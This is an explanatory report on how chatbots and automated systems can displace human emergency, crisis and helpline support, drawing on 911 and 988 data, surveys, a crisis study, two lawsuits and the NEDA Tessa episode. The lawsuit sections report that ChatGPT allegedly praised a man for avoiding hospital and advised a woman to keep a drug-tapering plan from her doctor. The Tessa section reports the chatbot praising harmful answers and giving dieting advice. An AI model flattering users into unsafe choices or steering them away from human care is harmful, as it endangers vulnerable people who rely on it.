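# When automated systems displace human help in emergencies

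## Human safety channels and how automation can displace them

People in danger have long relied on human safety channels, which are routes to help that end with a person able to act. Examples include an emergency call centre, a crisis line, a nurse on the ward, and staff who know the manual procedure for when equipment fails. Automated systems now work beside these channels and sometimes replace them. Chatbots answer questions about symptoms, voice software picks up calls, and phones report car crashes automatically. This automation sometimes reaches people who would otherwise have had no help, but it sometimes draws people, staff time or money away from the human channel. When that happens, a system that does well on its own tests can still leave people less safe.

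In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old man wakes at two in the morning with a pressure in his chest that will not go away. He feels foolish about calling an ambulance, so he types his symptoms into a chatbot. The reply lists heartburn, a strained muscle and heart trouble as possible causes, and advises him to call for help if the pain gets worse or spreads. The reply contains nothing false, but he takes it as permission to wait and goes back to bed.

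Whether the chatbot made him less safe depends on what he would have done without it. If he would have dialled 911, the US emergency number, this is displacement, meaning the use of an automated system by, or for, someone who would otherwise have got help through a human safety channel. If he would have taken an antacid and lain awake until morning, it is gap-filling, meaning use by someone who would otherwise have had no help. In that case, even a weak warning is more than he would have had. The conversation could be word for word the same in both cases, so nobody can tell displacement from gap-filling by reading the log.

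### What happens on an emergency call

The US Department of Transportation (USDOT), in its system description for next-generation 911, divides the work of a 911 centre into steps. Someone answers the call, determines the nature of the emergency, determines and verifies the location, updates that location if the caller is on a mobile phone, and identifies the agency that should respond. In some centres the call-taker, who answers and questions the caller, also dispatches the responders, while in others a colleague does.

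Emergency call-takers need to know where to send help. The National 911 Program's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) tells callers to have ready the street address, the room or apartment number in a large building, and the number they are calling from. The phone does not always supply these details. A mobile phone without active service can still dial 911, but it sends no location, and the call-taker cannot call back if the line drops. An internet phone shows the address its owner last registered, which may be wrong.

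The questions come next. Many centres use a protocol, a fixed sequence of questions that quickly gets the relevant facts from a frightened caller. The purpose is triage, which means sorting cases by urgency. Triage ends in a disposition, a recommended course of action that can range from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

Call-takers at many centres can then coach a caller through first aid, help for choking, or cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR, the chest compressions that keep blood moving when the heart has stopped). *America's 911 System Is Facing Its Own Emergency* (Duncan, 2026) cites an industry estimate that US call-takers assist with CPR about 320,000 times a year. According to the American Heart Association's *T-CPR Taskforce*, as much as half of all bystander CPR in communities whose centres give these instructions is directly due to them. By not calling, the man in the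 invented case gave up this coaching as well as a second opinion. If his heart had stopped during a 911 call, a call-taker could have coached someone in the house through CPR, with an ambulance already on its way. The centre's part normally ends when the ambulance crew takes over, and any follow-up falls to the hospital or the patient's own doctor.

### What happens on a crisis line

The US suicide and crisis line, 988, opened under that number in July 2022. *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress, describes a network of more than 200 independent centres that take calls, texts and online chats. Callers pick a service from a menu, and the system routes them to a local centre by their approximate location. It routes texts by the phone's area code and chats by the postal code the person enters. If no local counsellor answers a call within about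 two minutes, or a text or chat within about five, the contact goes to a national backup centre. The delay is a compromise between answering quickly and reaching a local counsellor, who knows much more than a backup counsellor about nearby clinics and mobile crisis teams.

Once a person is connected, counsellors introduce themselves, ask whether the person is safe, and listen, according to the Cleveland Clinic. They may ask more questions and suggest ways of coping. They can also refer the person to local services, or call the emergency services if they judge it necessary. The federal plan for the line also sets requirements for follow-up.

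On a 911 call, the conversation is mostly a way to get a crew to the right address. On a crisis line, the conversation is a large part of the help, but the counsellor can also decide that it is not enough and send someone. People who overlook that second role can more easily assume that software that talks well could do a counsellor's job than a 911 dispatcher's.

### Where the human channels fall short

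Emergency lines do not always answer at once, so a chatbot should not be compared with one that does. Under the National Emergency Number Association's standard, reproduced in Morgan 911's *Learn more about NENA Standards*, a centre must answer 90% of its 911 calls within 15 seconds and should answer 95% within 20. Many centres miss this standard. Duncan describes a woman in Oakland, California, who began to bleed heavily at home in July 2023, a few weeks after giving birth. She and her husband called repeatedly on two phones, but nobody picked up. Oakland's average answer time that year was 55 seconds. By 2025 it had fallen below 20 seconds, but call-takers still answered only 71% of calls within 15 seconds. In Columbia, South Carolina, Government Technology found from the centre's monthly reports that nearly 23% of 911 calls in 2025 ended before anyone answered. Those callers waited 24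 seconds on average before disconnecting, though some had presumably misdialled.

The 988 line's performance varies by contact method, state and language. In fiscal year 2025 its counsellors answered 89 to 90% of calls, in about 30 seconds on average, according to GAO's *National Crisis and Support Hotlines* (2026). For chats, the monthly answer rate ranged from 77 to 95%, and average waits ranged from about one to five minutes. Waits for texts ran up to nine minutes. Some people disconnect because they have changed their minds, so an unanswered contact is not always a failure of the line. But that can't easily explain the differences between states. GAO found that call answer rates in September 2025 ranged from about 57% in one state to 100% in another. People who ask for Spanish have no backup, because the national backup centres work only in English.

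Lines staffed by people can answer quickly. The Veterans Crisis Line, which has more than 1,100 responders of its own, answered 99% of calls within 20 seconds in the same fiscal year.

Much of this stems from understaffing. About a quarter of the posts in US 911 centres were vacant between 2019 and 2022, according to figures collected by Duncan, and in a 2025 survey, 74% of nearly 1,400 professionals worked in centres that were struggling to fill posts. A dispatcher earns a little over $56,000 a year on average, compared with nearly $80,000 for a police officer. Vacancies lead to overtime, which wears people out and causes more of them to leave. GAO interviewed officials from eleven states and territories about 988. Officials in five reported trouble recruiting and keeping staff, and officials in four reported trouble with funding.

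Human channels can also disappear for reasons other than automation. The 988 service for LGBTQ youth received 1,752 contacts in September 2022, its first month, and 69,571 in June 2025. The federal government ended the service in July 2025. *As HHS Restores the LGBTQ 988 Suicide and Crisis Line Under Pressure* (October 2026), from the health policy research group KFF, describes its restoration and the questions that were still open.

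Other people never try the channel. An ambulance ride in the United States can be expensive. Suicidal thoughts carry a stigma, and a person who admits to them may fear that the counsellor will send the police. Some people do not want to be a burden. The National Alliance on Mental Illness (NAMI, 2023) notes that people worry about whether their trouble counts as a crisis, and assures them that 988 has no minimum level of distress. The *Frequently Asked Questions* about 911 list persistent chest pain or pressure among the reasons to call, but open with a complaint that non-emergency calls overload the system. A person who is unsure what their chest pain means could find support there for either calling or not calling.

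*Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?* (Wise, 2026) reports that fewer than one in five people in crisis use 988. Some of the others have a therapist, a friend or an emergency department, but an automated system that reached even a small part of those who have nobody could do a lot of good.

### Four ways displacement happens

In the chest pain case, the person in danger chose the system. Displacement by choice is the hardest kind to count, because no organisation decides on it and nobody at the 911 centre learns of a call that was never made.

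In other cases, the organisation makes the choice for its callers. It may close its human line and direct people to software, as an American eating disorders charity set out to do in 2023, or it may use software to screen callers before they reach a human. Emergency centres are moving towards screening. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of US 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, so the figure includes centres still deciding whether to adopt it. The 740 professionals in the survey wanted AI to start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. Some short-staffed centres already give it their non-emergency calls, according to Iowa Public Radio's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026). There is a good case for this, because having software take calls about lost property frees call-takers for emergencies such as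 cardiac arrests. The risk is that someone having a heart attack may call the non-emergency number because they don't want to make a fuss. That caller's safety depends on the handover from the automated system to a human. In a warm handover, the system stays on the line until the human answers.

Automation can also displace human help without any reduction in staff. Suppose a nurse who used to look in on each patient every hour now relies on a monitor to sound an alarm. If she checks less often than the monitor's failures warrant, that is automation complacency. Automation bias is following an automated system's advice, or its silence, against other available evidence. The nurse would show this bias if she looked in, saw that the patient was grey and sweating, and still trusted the quiet monitor over what she saw. In both cases, the patient loses part of the human channel.

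Finally, automated alerts can use up responders' time. When a phone or an alarm reports an emergency by itself, someone has to check whether the emergency is real. US centres already have to do this for fake calls from old mobile phones, which the *Frequently Asked Questions* describe as a burden on the system. This is displacement in a slightly looser sense, because the person who loses out may never have used the device. She is the next caller, who has to wait while the call-taker or crew she needs deals with a false alert, such as one from a phone that fell off a roof rack.

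Any of the four may also weaken a channel over time by reducing its use, because managers plan staff and budgets around demand and skills fade without practice. The administrator of 988 already forecasts contact volume to help states work out how many counsellors they need. If contacts fell, states could end up with fewer counsellors, and people who still called would wait longer. So far demand has risen instead. Contact volume in March 2026 was 15% higher than a year earlier, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026). Losing some less urgent contacts might therefore ease the pressure on the line.

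### Why a good test score does not settle the matter

Developers usually report standalone performance, which is how well a system does when tested without real users and without comparison to what those users would otherwise have done. Two common measures are sensitivity, the share of real emergencies that a detector flags, and specificity, the share of non-emergencies that it leaves alone. Suppose 1,000 people write to a system and 20 of them are in real danger. With a sensitivity of 90%, it flags 18 of the 20 and misses two. With a specificity of 95%, it also flags 49 of the 980 who are in no danger. Where a system sorts cases into several levels of urgency, the corresponding errors are under-triage, rating a case as less urgent than it is, and over-triage, rating it as more urgent. Under-triage can leave a man with a heart attack in bed, while over-triage can send an ambulance to someone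 with heartburn and make it unavailable to anyone else for half an hour.

Human call-takers make these errors too, and their managers can measure them. The American Heart Association's *Telecommunicator CPR Recommendations and Performance Measures* call for each centre to calculate its call-takers' sensitivity by dividing the cardiac arrests they recognised by all the cardiac arrests that ambulance crews confirmed. A centre needs ambulance records for this, because its own recordings do not show which arrests its staff missed. A chatbot's developer usually has no such records for people who closed the app and did not seek help.

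Even a perfect measurement of a system's sensitivity would not show whether the system makes people safer. Suppose 100 people with heart attacks consult a system, which tells 90 of them to call an ambulance and ten to wait, and all of them follow its advice. If all 100 would otherwise have called immediately, the system has harmed ten people and helped nobody. If none of them would have called, it has got an ambulance to 90 people who would have gone without. The sensitivity is 90% in both cases, but the net safety effect differs. The net safety effect is the difference in harm between a world with the system and the same world without it. It includes effects on people who were not part of the test, such as a caller who waits behind a false alert, or one who gets through sooner because software took the routine calls.

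*Meeting Adolescents' Mental Health Needs Through 988 and Crisis Support* (2026), from PolicyLab, a research centre at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, describes a study of suicides at ages 15 to 34 after 988 launched. There were 4,400 fewer deaths than earlier trends projected, a difference of 11%, and in the states that used 988 most the difference was 18%. We would expect this pattern if 988 saves lives, but the projection is only an estimate of how many people would have died without it, and PolicyLab acknowledges that the data do not show cause.

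## Why people in an emergency ask a chatbot instead of calling for help

Someone in the United States with a worrying symptom at two in the morning can call 911, go to an emergency department, wait for a doctor's office to open, or ask someone for advice. They can now also ask a chatbot, which answers at any hour, costs little or nothing, and doesn't commit them to anything, whereas a 911 call may bring an ambulance and later a bill. People who are certain they are having a heart attack have little reason to ask a chatbot. Those who do ask are more likely to be unsure, so the chatbot can influence whether they call for help when no human helper knows yet that something is wrong.

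### The reasons people give

Three national surveys asked Americans why they use AI for health. KFF (2026) polled 1,343 adults between 24 February and 2 March 2026, and 32% had used it for information or advice about their physical or mental health in the past year. The polling firm Gallup surveyed 5,660 adults between October and December 2025 for West Health, a group of non-profits concerned with healthcare costs. A quarter had used AI for health advice, according to West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI Before, After, and Sometimes Instead of* (2026). Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in the last full week of June 2026 for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. Pew offered eight health-related reasons for using a chatbot, and 34% of adults chose at least one.

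| Reason | KFF: % of past-year users who call it a major reason | West Health: % of past-30-day users | Pew Research Center: % of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting an answer quickly | 65 | 71 | 28 |
| Looking things up before seeing a doctor, or deciding whether to | 41 | 59 | 15 |
| Privacy or embarrassment | 36 | 18 | 18 |
| Cost | 19 | 27 did not want to pay; 14 could not | 22 |
| No doctor or appointment available | 18 | 16 | not asked |

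Pew's percentages look low because their base includes people who never use chatbots for health. The 28% who wanted quick information make up about four-fifths of the people who do use them for health.

Speed is at the top of all three lists, but it probably means something different in an emergency. A chatbot is much quicker than a doctor's appointment, which can take weeks to get, but not much quicker than 911, which usually answers within seconds. Somebody in danger at night may turn to a chatbot because the only other options are calling an ambulance or waiting until morning. In the West Health survey, 42% of recent users had wanted help outside normal business hours.

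Cost and access matter most to people who are young or poor. Among KFF's users under 30, 38% gave the lack of a regular doctor or an available appointment as a major reason, compared with 6% of users aged 50 and over. In the West Health survey, 32% of users in households earning less than $24,000 a year had used AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more. Some people are surely using chatbots in place of care they can't get, but most users have a doctor. Pew found that 48% of upper-income adults use chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults. Use also falls with age, from 44% of adults under 30 to 17% of those 65 and over. Heart attacks and strokes mostly happen to older people, so the age group with the most medical emergencies is the least likely to use chatbots for health.

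Some people ask a chatbot because they aren't sure the problem is serious, which is the reason closest to the chest pain case. KFF found that 16% of all adults had used AI in the past year to help decide whether to see a doctor or seek medical care, and 7% to help decide whether to seek professional mental health care. Pew put the figure for deciding whether to go to a doctor at 15%. These people are asking the chatbot for triage, which they might once have sought from a nurse, a pharmacist or a relative. Researchers have tested how well chatbots do this.

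People can act on a chatbot's answer without trusting it much. In the West Health survey, only 4% of recent users strongly trusted the accuracy of AI health information, and about a third distrusted it. The man with chest pain needed only a plausible reason to wait. Past experience with doctors can also lead people to ask a chatbot. In the same survey, 21% of recent users said one reason they used AI was that a provider had dismissed or ignored them.

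Neither Gallup nor Pew asked about the fear of burdening other people. It does come up in research on mental health crises.

### How many people skip care

In KFF's poll, 42% of people who had asked AI about their physical health did not follow up with a doctor or other professional, nor did 58% of those who had asked about their mental health. Younger people followed up less often on physical health. Of all adults under 30, 36% had asked AI about it and 21% had asked but not followed up, which is more than half of those who asked.

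Someone who asked how much iron there is in lentils counts the same in these figures as someone who asked about chest pain, so the figures don't measure how many people missed care they needed. They also don't show what people would have done without AI. Some would have seen a doctor, and others would have searched the web or done nothing.

Gallup came closer to measuring displacement because it asked about visits that people would otherwise have made. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports that 14% of recent users had skipped a visit to a provider in the past 30 days because of what AI told them. Most recent users (84%) still saw a provider. Gallup projects the 14% to about 14 million adults, but this is hard to reconcile with its estimate that about 66 million adults have ever used AI for health, since 14% of 66 million is roughly nine million.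 The percentage is therefore safer to rely on than the headcount.

Skipping a visit can be a good outcome. A person with a cold who stays at home saves money and leaves an appointment free for someone sicker. In the same survey, 19% of users credited AI with helping them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures, and 22% with helping them identify a problem earlier, but 11% of recent users had received advice from AI that they believed was unsafe. These figures reflect users' own judgments, and someone who recently stayed at home when they needed care may not know it yet. The survey also could not include anyone who died after skipping a visit.

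None of the three surveys measured emergencies. Their questions covered doctors and other providers without separating a 911 call or a trip to the emergency department from a routine appointment. Many of the questions people had put to AI were not urgent. In the West Health survey, 59% of recent users had asked about nutrition or exercise, about as many as had asked about physical symptoms. Even a small share of emergencies could matter at this scale. If one in a thousand of nine million people who skipped a visit had an emergency, that would be 9,000 people in a month. We would have to weigh them against the people whom a chatbot persuaded to get help in time, and we can't estimate either number from the surveys.

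### What people did in a mental health crisis

The most detailed evidence on what people do during a crisis comes from a small study by researchers at Microsoft, several universities and the charity Mental Health America. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected written accounts from 53 US adults who had turned to AI during a mental health crisis. They defined a crisis as an acute, overwhelming emotional state that disrupts normal functioning and that a person's usual ways of coping can't handle. They also interviewed 16 experts, six of them clinicians and the rest advocates for particular communities.

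The researchers recruited respondents through Mental Health America's website and newsletter in May and June 2025, and gave each a $50 gift card for completing a survey of about 45 minutes. Respondents described their most memorable episode, explaining why they had turned to AI, whether they had considered anyone else, and what they did immediately afterwards. They were mostly young and female, and more than half had household incomes under $60,000. About two-thirds had used ChatGPT in the episode they described.

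Trouble with another person set off the crisis in 40% of cases. One respondent's only support was a boyfriend, who was the source of the trouble. For others, an existing condition had got worse (28%) or life in general had become too much (25%). Four of the 53 respondents had turned to AI while actively suicidal, so the study mostly covers severe distress rather than immediate danger to life. One respondent also had a physical symptom, a heart rate that had reached 200, and asked ChatGPT what was causing it and when to go to hospital.

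Respondents most often chose AI because they feared that other people would judge them (33%), had no access to a professional or a friend at that moment (32%), or did not want to burden anyone (26%). Some of those without access had a regular therapist, but as one clinician noted, crises can happen outside office hours. One respondent chose AI because it took the least effort.

Most respondents had people they could turn to. Only 7.5% had never tried reaching out to friends in a crisis and 15% had never tried family, but 53% had never tried a helpline. Just three respondents said they were often or always likely to use one.

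Afterwards, 22% used a coping technique that the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. Ajmani and colleagues count all of these as positive actions, 60% in total, though only the last two groups, 38% of the sample, reached another person. One respondent, who calmed down enough to wait until morning and then called a therapist, described the chatbot as a "life-saving bridge". Another 16%, eight or nine people, went to sleep. The researchers consider this less desirable than a positive action, but a sign that the immediate danger had eased. That is reasonable for many people in acute distress, who may well feel better after a night's rest. Sleep would be a bad sign in the man with chest pain, because his heart attack would continue while he slept.

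Nobody called a helpline, not even the people whose chatbot kept recommending one. One of these people found the repeated advice frustrating, gave up on the conversation and went to bed.

Most of these respondents had never tried a helpline and few expected to use one, so most of them probably would not have called one that night even without a chatbot. This suggests that chatbots fill a gap rather than draw people away from crisis lines. Displacement of friends, family and therapists is more plausible, because respondents had used these channels before and many could have used them again. Fear of judgement and fear of being a burden fit either explanation. Without a chatbot, a frightened person might have told nobody, or might have hesitated for an hour and then phoned a sister. The study cannot distinguish gap-filling from displacement because it did not compare respondents with similar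 people who had no chatbot.

The sample also limits the conclusions. Everyone in it was 18 or older, had used AI in a crisis, had survived, and was in touch with a mental health charity. People who considered a chatbot but called 988 instead could not take part. Nearly four in five respondents were satisfied with the conversation, but that share may be too high if people who had bad experiences avoided the topic. The researchers did not collect transcripts, so they relied on respondents' memories of what the chatbots wrote.

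The experts were more cautious than the users. One, who runs a support group for people with obsessive compulsive disorder, warned that seeking reassurance is a common compulsion and that a chatbot can feed it. A chatbot will answer the same question every time, even after a friend would have tired of it.

### Two lawsuits about help not sought

In two lawsuits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, families or lawyers have tried to identify the specific help that the chatbot displaced and when. No court has yet tested their allegations. Lawsuits also come from the worst outcomes, because people don't sue when a chatbot sends them to hospital in time. These cases therefore cannot show how common such harm is, but they do show what it takes to prove displacement in even one case.

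Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor in Florida, filed the first of these lawsuits in San Francisco in July 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), written by his lawyers, describes several years of illness during which doctors largely dismissed his symptoms. He began asking ChatGPT about his health in 2024. Early replies told him to consult a healthcare provider, but he alleges that this advice became rarer as the conversations grew longer and more personal.

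In June 2025 Winters had a dizzy spell at home, and four days later a worse one while preaching. Church staff called emergency medical personnel, who examined him and judged that he appeared stable. According to the complaint, ChatGPT then attributed his dizziness to dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure, and encouraged him to rest in a recliner. When he said people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to the hospital, it allegedly called his choice "incredibly brave". Winters recalled being told that an emergency department would run the usual tests and send him home, in an interview reported by KYMA's *Florida man sues OpenAI after ChatGPT's guidance lands him in the hospital* (2026).

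On 13 July, he developed chest pain and shortness of breath and called 911 himself. Hours earlier, ChatGPT had allegedly described tenderness in his groin as "not something dangerous". Doctors found large blood clots in both lungs (a pulmonary embolism) and attributed them to his lack of movement. He survived but needed weeks of help with standing, walking and eating.

OpenAI replied that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. It also argued that attributing people's medical decisions to chatbots alone oversimplifies a much larger problem.

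To show that the chatbot kept him from getting human help, Winters would first need to establish that he would otherwise have seen a doctor between the dizzy spell in church and the embolism five weeks later. Unusually, his chat logs could help him establish this, because they allegedly show other people urging him to get care and the chatbot arguing against it. He also had qualified advice at home from his wife, a registered nurse. OpenAI could respond that he might have stayed at home anyway, because his frustration with doctors began well before he used ChatGPT and emergency personnel had just found him stable.

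He would also need to show that a doctor would have prevented the embolism. His own doctors thought smaller clots might have caused the earlier symptoms, in which case a scan in June might have found them in time. But if the clots were already there at the first dizzy spell, they formed before his weeks in the recliner, which makes it harder to blame those weeks for the whole illness. His claim about the recliner also does not depend on displacement, because if ChatGPT's advice to keep still caused the clots, it harmed him even if he would never have seen a doctor. Gap-filling can leave a person worse off than no help at all when the advice is dangerous.

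The second case concerns Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with epilepsy who died on 12 February 2026. Her parents sued in California that October. Wan had taken lamotrigine, an anti-seizure drug, for several years. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman's death* (2026) reports that she was about to lose her job and feared that problems with her memory and speech would make it hard to find another, so she asked ChatGPT to help her reduce the dose. It allegedly drew up a schedule to take her from 400 milligrams a day to none in about 25 days, and later sped it up. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) reports that doctors called the reduction unsafe and warned that it could trigger seizures.

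Her chat logs contain at least 158 questions about her concerns with coming off the drug. ChatGPT occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but usually it did not. The family alleges that she had seizures as the dose fell, that ChatGPT explained her symptoms as part of recovery, and that at one point it advised her not to tell her doctor about the plan. OpenAI's position in the Florida case was that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, and that position would also apply here.

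The help at issue in this case is mostly a conversation with a doctor in the weeks before she died. A doctor could have looked into the memory problems, offered a different drug or supervised a slower reduction. Her parents would need to show that without ChatGPT she would have had that conversation or stayed on her dose. She asked many questions, which suggests that she was worried and open to advice. The alleged suggestion to keep the plan from her doctor is the most direct evidence of displacement in either lawsuit. But she had her own reasons for wanting to stop, and she might have done it alone, perhaps all at once, which is generally more dangerous than reducing the dose gradually.

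The cause of death is a further difficulty, because the medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which can also kill people who take their medication as prescribed. No court has tested the claim that the reduction contributed to her death, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026). Her parents would have to prove that link even if they could show that she would otherwise have called her doctor.

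## Helplines that put software in place of staff

Scott Winters and Bowen Wan each chose to ask a chatbot, but when a helpline brings in software, the organisation makes that choice for everyone who contacts it. It can close the human line and offer only software (full replacement), have software question people before a human answers (screening), or keep the human line open and offer software beside it. The same program can be fairly safe in one arrangement and dangerous in another, depending on whether someone who needs a human can still reach one.

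The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), the largest US charity in its field, came closest to fully replacing its helpline staff with software. In spring 2023 it began closing its helpline and promoting a chatbot called Tessa. It withdrew Tessa two days before the helpline's last conversations with humans were due to end.

### The helpline and its closure

NEDA opened the helpline in 1999, and people used it by phone, text and online chat. It received 69,718 requests for help in 2022 and had six paid staff and about 200 volunteers, according to Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline to Replace Human Staff With AI Chatbot*. NEDA counted 90 to 165 volunteers at any one time. The paid associates trained and supervised the volunteers, monitored every emergency and took over the conversation if necessary, according to Abbie Harper, one of the associates, in Labor Notes' *A Union Busting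 Chatbot?* (2023).

NEDA's managers called the service a referral centre and information provider, not a crisis line, but people in crisis used it. Contacts more than doubled during the pandemic, and Harper reports that those involving suicide, self-harm or child protection nearly tripled. In KFF Health News' *What Does a Chatbot Know About Eating Disorders?*, a volunteer recalls a suicidal girl who said she was 11. She had just told her parents about her eating disorder, and they had replied that they didn't believe in eating disorders and that she should eat more. Some people contacted the helpline repeatedly because they had nobody else to tell, so for them it was a human safety channel.

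The helpline was also slow. Staff and volunteers could not respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and replies to messages could take six to 11 days. Lauren Smolar, a NEDA vice-president, told KFF Health News that such waits were unacceptable even for people who only wanted to know their treatment options.

On 31 March 2023 the chair of NEDA's board told the helpline staff that they would lose their jobs and that he expected the chatbot Tessa to take over around 1 June. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), an email to volunteers the same day announced a change to "a moderated, fully automated resource". Harper made the plan public in her Labor Notes article in early May, and a national radio report followed on 24 May. By then the phone line was closing or had closed, and a recording soon directed callers to the website. The human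 chat service was to stop on 1 June.

### Two accounts of the motive

The dismissed staff believed that NEDA was punishing them for forming a union. In summer 2022 they had asked for adequate staffing, continuing training and chances of promotion, but not for more pay. When little changed, they asked NEDA to recognise a union, and it refused. The National Labor Relations Board's election record, *National Eating Disorders Association* (2023), shows that they filed for a vote in January 2023 and won it four to none on 17 March. The result became official on 27 March, and four days later the staff heard that they would lose their jobs.

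NEDA denied any connection. Its managers pointed to the rise in crisis contacts and the legal risk this brought. In their email to volunteers, they said NEDA now counted as a mandated reporter, an organisation with a legal duty to report dangers such as child abuse, which had raised its insurance premiums and changed its training. Smolar said that the volunteers had no crisis training and that people in crisis should contact 988. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, told VentureBeat that the charity had been evaluating the closure for three years.

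The timing supports the staff's account but doesn't refute NEDA's. NEDA could have worried about liability for years and still have acted when it did because of the vote. The labour board never decided the matter. NLRB's *NEDA* (2023) records a charge against NEDA received on 3 April, and a second NLRB record lists another from 8 May. The board approved the withdrawal of both on 31 May. People withdraw charges both when they settle and when they give up, so the withdrawals favour neither side.

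Whether Tessa displaced anyone depends partly on why NEDA closed the helpline. If NEDA would have closed it anyway, the alternative to Tessa was no NEDA service, and Tessa could replace only part of the lost service. If having a chatbot ready made the closure easier to decide on or defend, the software helped displace the staff. NEDA's managers announced the closure and the move to Tessa together, which suggests that the chatbot at least made the decision easier to present.

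A NEDA spokesperson later told Gizmodo that Tessa was "NOT a replacement for the Helpline", and Thompson told VentureBeat that no chatbot could replace human interaction. In a statement on 7 June, Thompson wrote that the decisions about the helpline and Tessa were separate and "may have become conflated". Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, the psychologist who led Tessa's development, also said it was never meant to replace the helpline and called it "an entirely different service", according to Social Care Today (2023).

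Fitzsimmons-Craft was right about what her team had built. NEDA's denial is harder to reconcile with what its board chair had told the staff in March. NEDA's website still advertised a text service staffed by volunteers from a separate charity, Crisis Text Line, but NEDA was ending its own human support while it promoted Tessa. A visitor who wanted to talk to someone at NEDA would have found the chatbot instead.

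### What the trial of Tessa tested

NEDA had funded Tessa's development in 2018. Only about 20% of people with eating disorders get formal treatment, and Fitzsimmons-Craft's team wanted to see whether technology could reach some of the others. Tessa offered a short course called Body Positive for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* describes an introduction and eight sessions of about ten minutes each, on subjects such as the ideal of thinness, critical comments, exercise and bingeing. Tessa was rule-based, meaning it could only send replies that people had written in advance. The introduction warned users that no person was moderating the conversation in real time.

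Fitzsimmons-Craft, Chan and colleagues tested the course in a randomised trial, published online in December 2021 as *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention*. They recruited about 700 women who had screened as high risk for an eating disorder and randomly assigned them to the chatbot or a waiting list. They mainly wanted to know whether the chatbot would reduce two risk factors: worry about weight and shape, and acceptance of the thin ideal. They also looked at depression, anxiety and whether the women developed an eating disorder.

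The chatbot group were encouraged to have two conversations a week. HMP Global Learning Network reports that their worries about weight and body image had fallen more than those of the women on the waiting list at both three and six months. *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents' Body Image and Mental Health*, a trial of a different chatbot, describes Tessa as proven to reduce these worries and promising for preventing eating disorders. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the women who used Tessa would have improved more anyway. But the women on the waiting list knew they were getting nothing yet, so some of the difference could come from attention and the expectation of help rather than from the course.

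This is good evidence for gap-filling. A cheap course did more for women at risk than waiting did. The helpline had a different job:

| | Tessa's trial | NEDA's helpline |
|---|---|---|
| Who it served | Women at high risk of an eating disorder, average age 21 | Anyone who made contact, including children |
| What it offered | Eight scripted sessions | Conversation, information and referrals to treatment |
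| Who could step in during an emergency | Nobody was following the conversation live | A paid associate could take over |
| What success meant | Less worry about weight and shape months later | A prompt, useful answer, and noticing when someone was in danger |

Nobody in the trial gave up a human helpline to use Tessa, so the trial could not have detected the harm of doing so.

Tessa's developers had also published evidence that the chatbot could praise harmful answers, a weakness that would matter much more on a helpline. Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, and one answered that it was when she was underweight and could see her bones. The scripted reply praised her for recognising a moment of confidence and offered to help her feel that way more often. Another user, asked to set a small goal for healthy eating, wrote "Don't eat", and Tessa congratulated her on her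 hard work. A volunteer would probably have noticed the problem with both answers immediately. The developers fixed some of these problems, but KFF Health News reports that the chatbot still missed warning signs.

### The dieting advice and the withdrawal

Tessa's replies were scripted, so it could give a user the wrong reply but was not supposed to be able to generate new advice. In late May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked it how it supported people with eating disorders. It mentioned "healthy eating habits", and when she asked for details it recommended losing one to two pounds a week, eating no more than 2,000 calories a day and keeping a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Maxwell told Michigan Public that a focus on weight loss fuels an eating disorder, though such advice might sound harmless to most people.

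When Maxwell published her account, a NEDA vice-president accused her of "a flat out lie", then apologised and deleted the comments after seeing screenshots, according to Gizmodo. NEDA took down its chatbot Tessa on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent the organisation the evidence.

Cass, the company that ran Tessa, had changed the program in 2022. Its founder, Michiel Rauws, said an upgrade had added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI to compose new replies instead of choosing them from a script, and that NEDA's contract covered the change. Thompson said Cass had never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. Either way, the program on NEDA's website was no longer the one the researchers had tested, so their trial was not evidence that its answers were reliable.

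NEDA had earlier warnings about Tessa. In October 2022 the head of another eating disorders charity sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa urged her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit. Someone quickly removed the wording. Rauws said it came from the original script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. Rauws also said that early in 2023 NEDA had reported an unsuitable answer from the new generative feature. Thompson did not know which incident he meant. If Rauws is right, someone at NEDA had seen the feature give an unsuitable answer months before Maxwell did.

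Thompson defended Tessa's record to VentureBeat, saying that 5,289 people had used it, that traffic had risen by 600% in the previous week as people tried to trick it, and that only 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages (about 25) had been "off". The percentage is low partly because it counts every message, including any from the scripted course, where the program could not invent anything. The error rate could have been much higher among people who asked an open question about food or weight. Maxwell's opening question was one that a new visitor to a helpline might well ask, not an attempt to trick the program.

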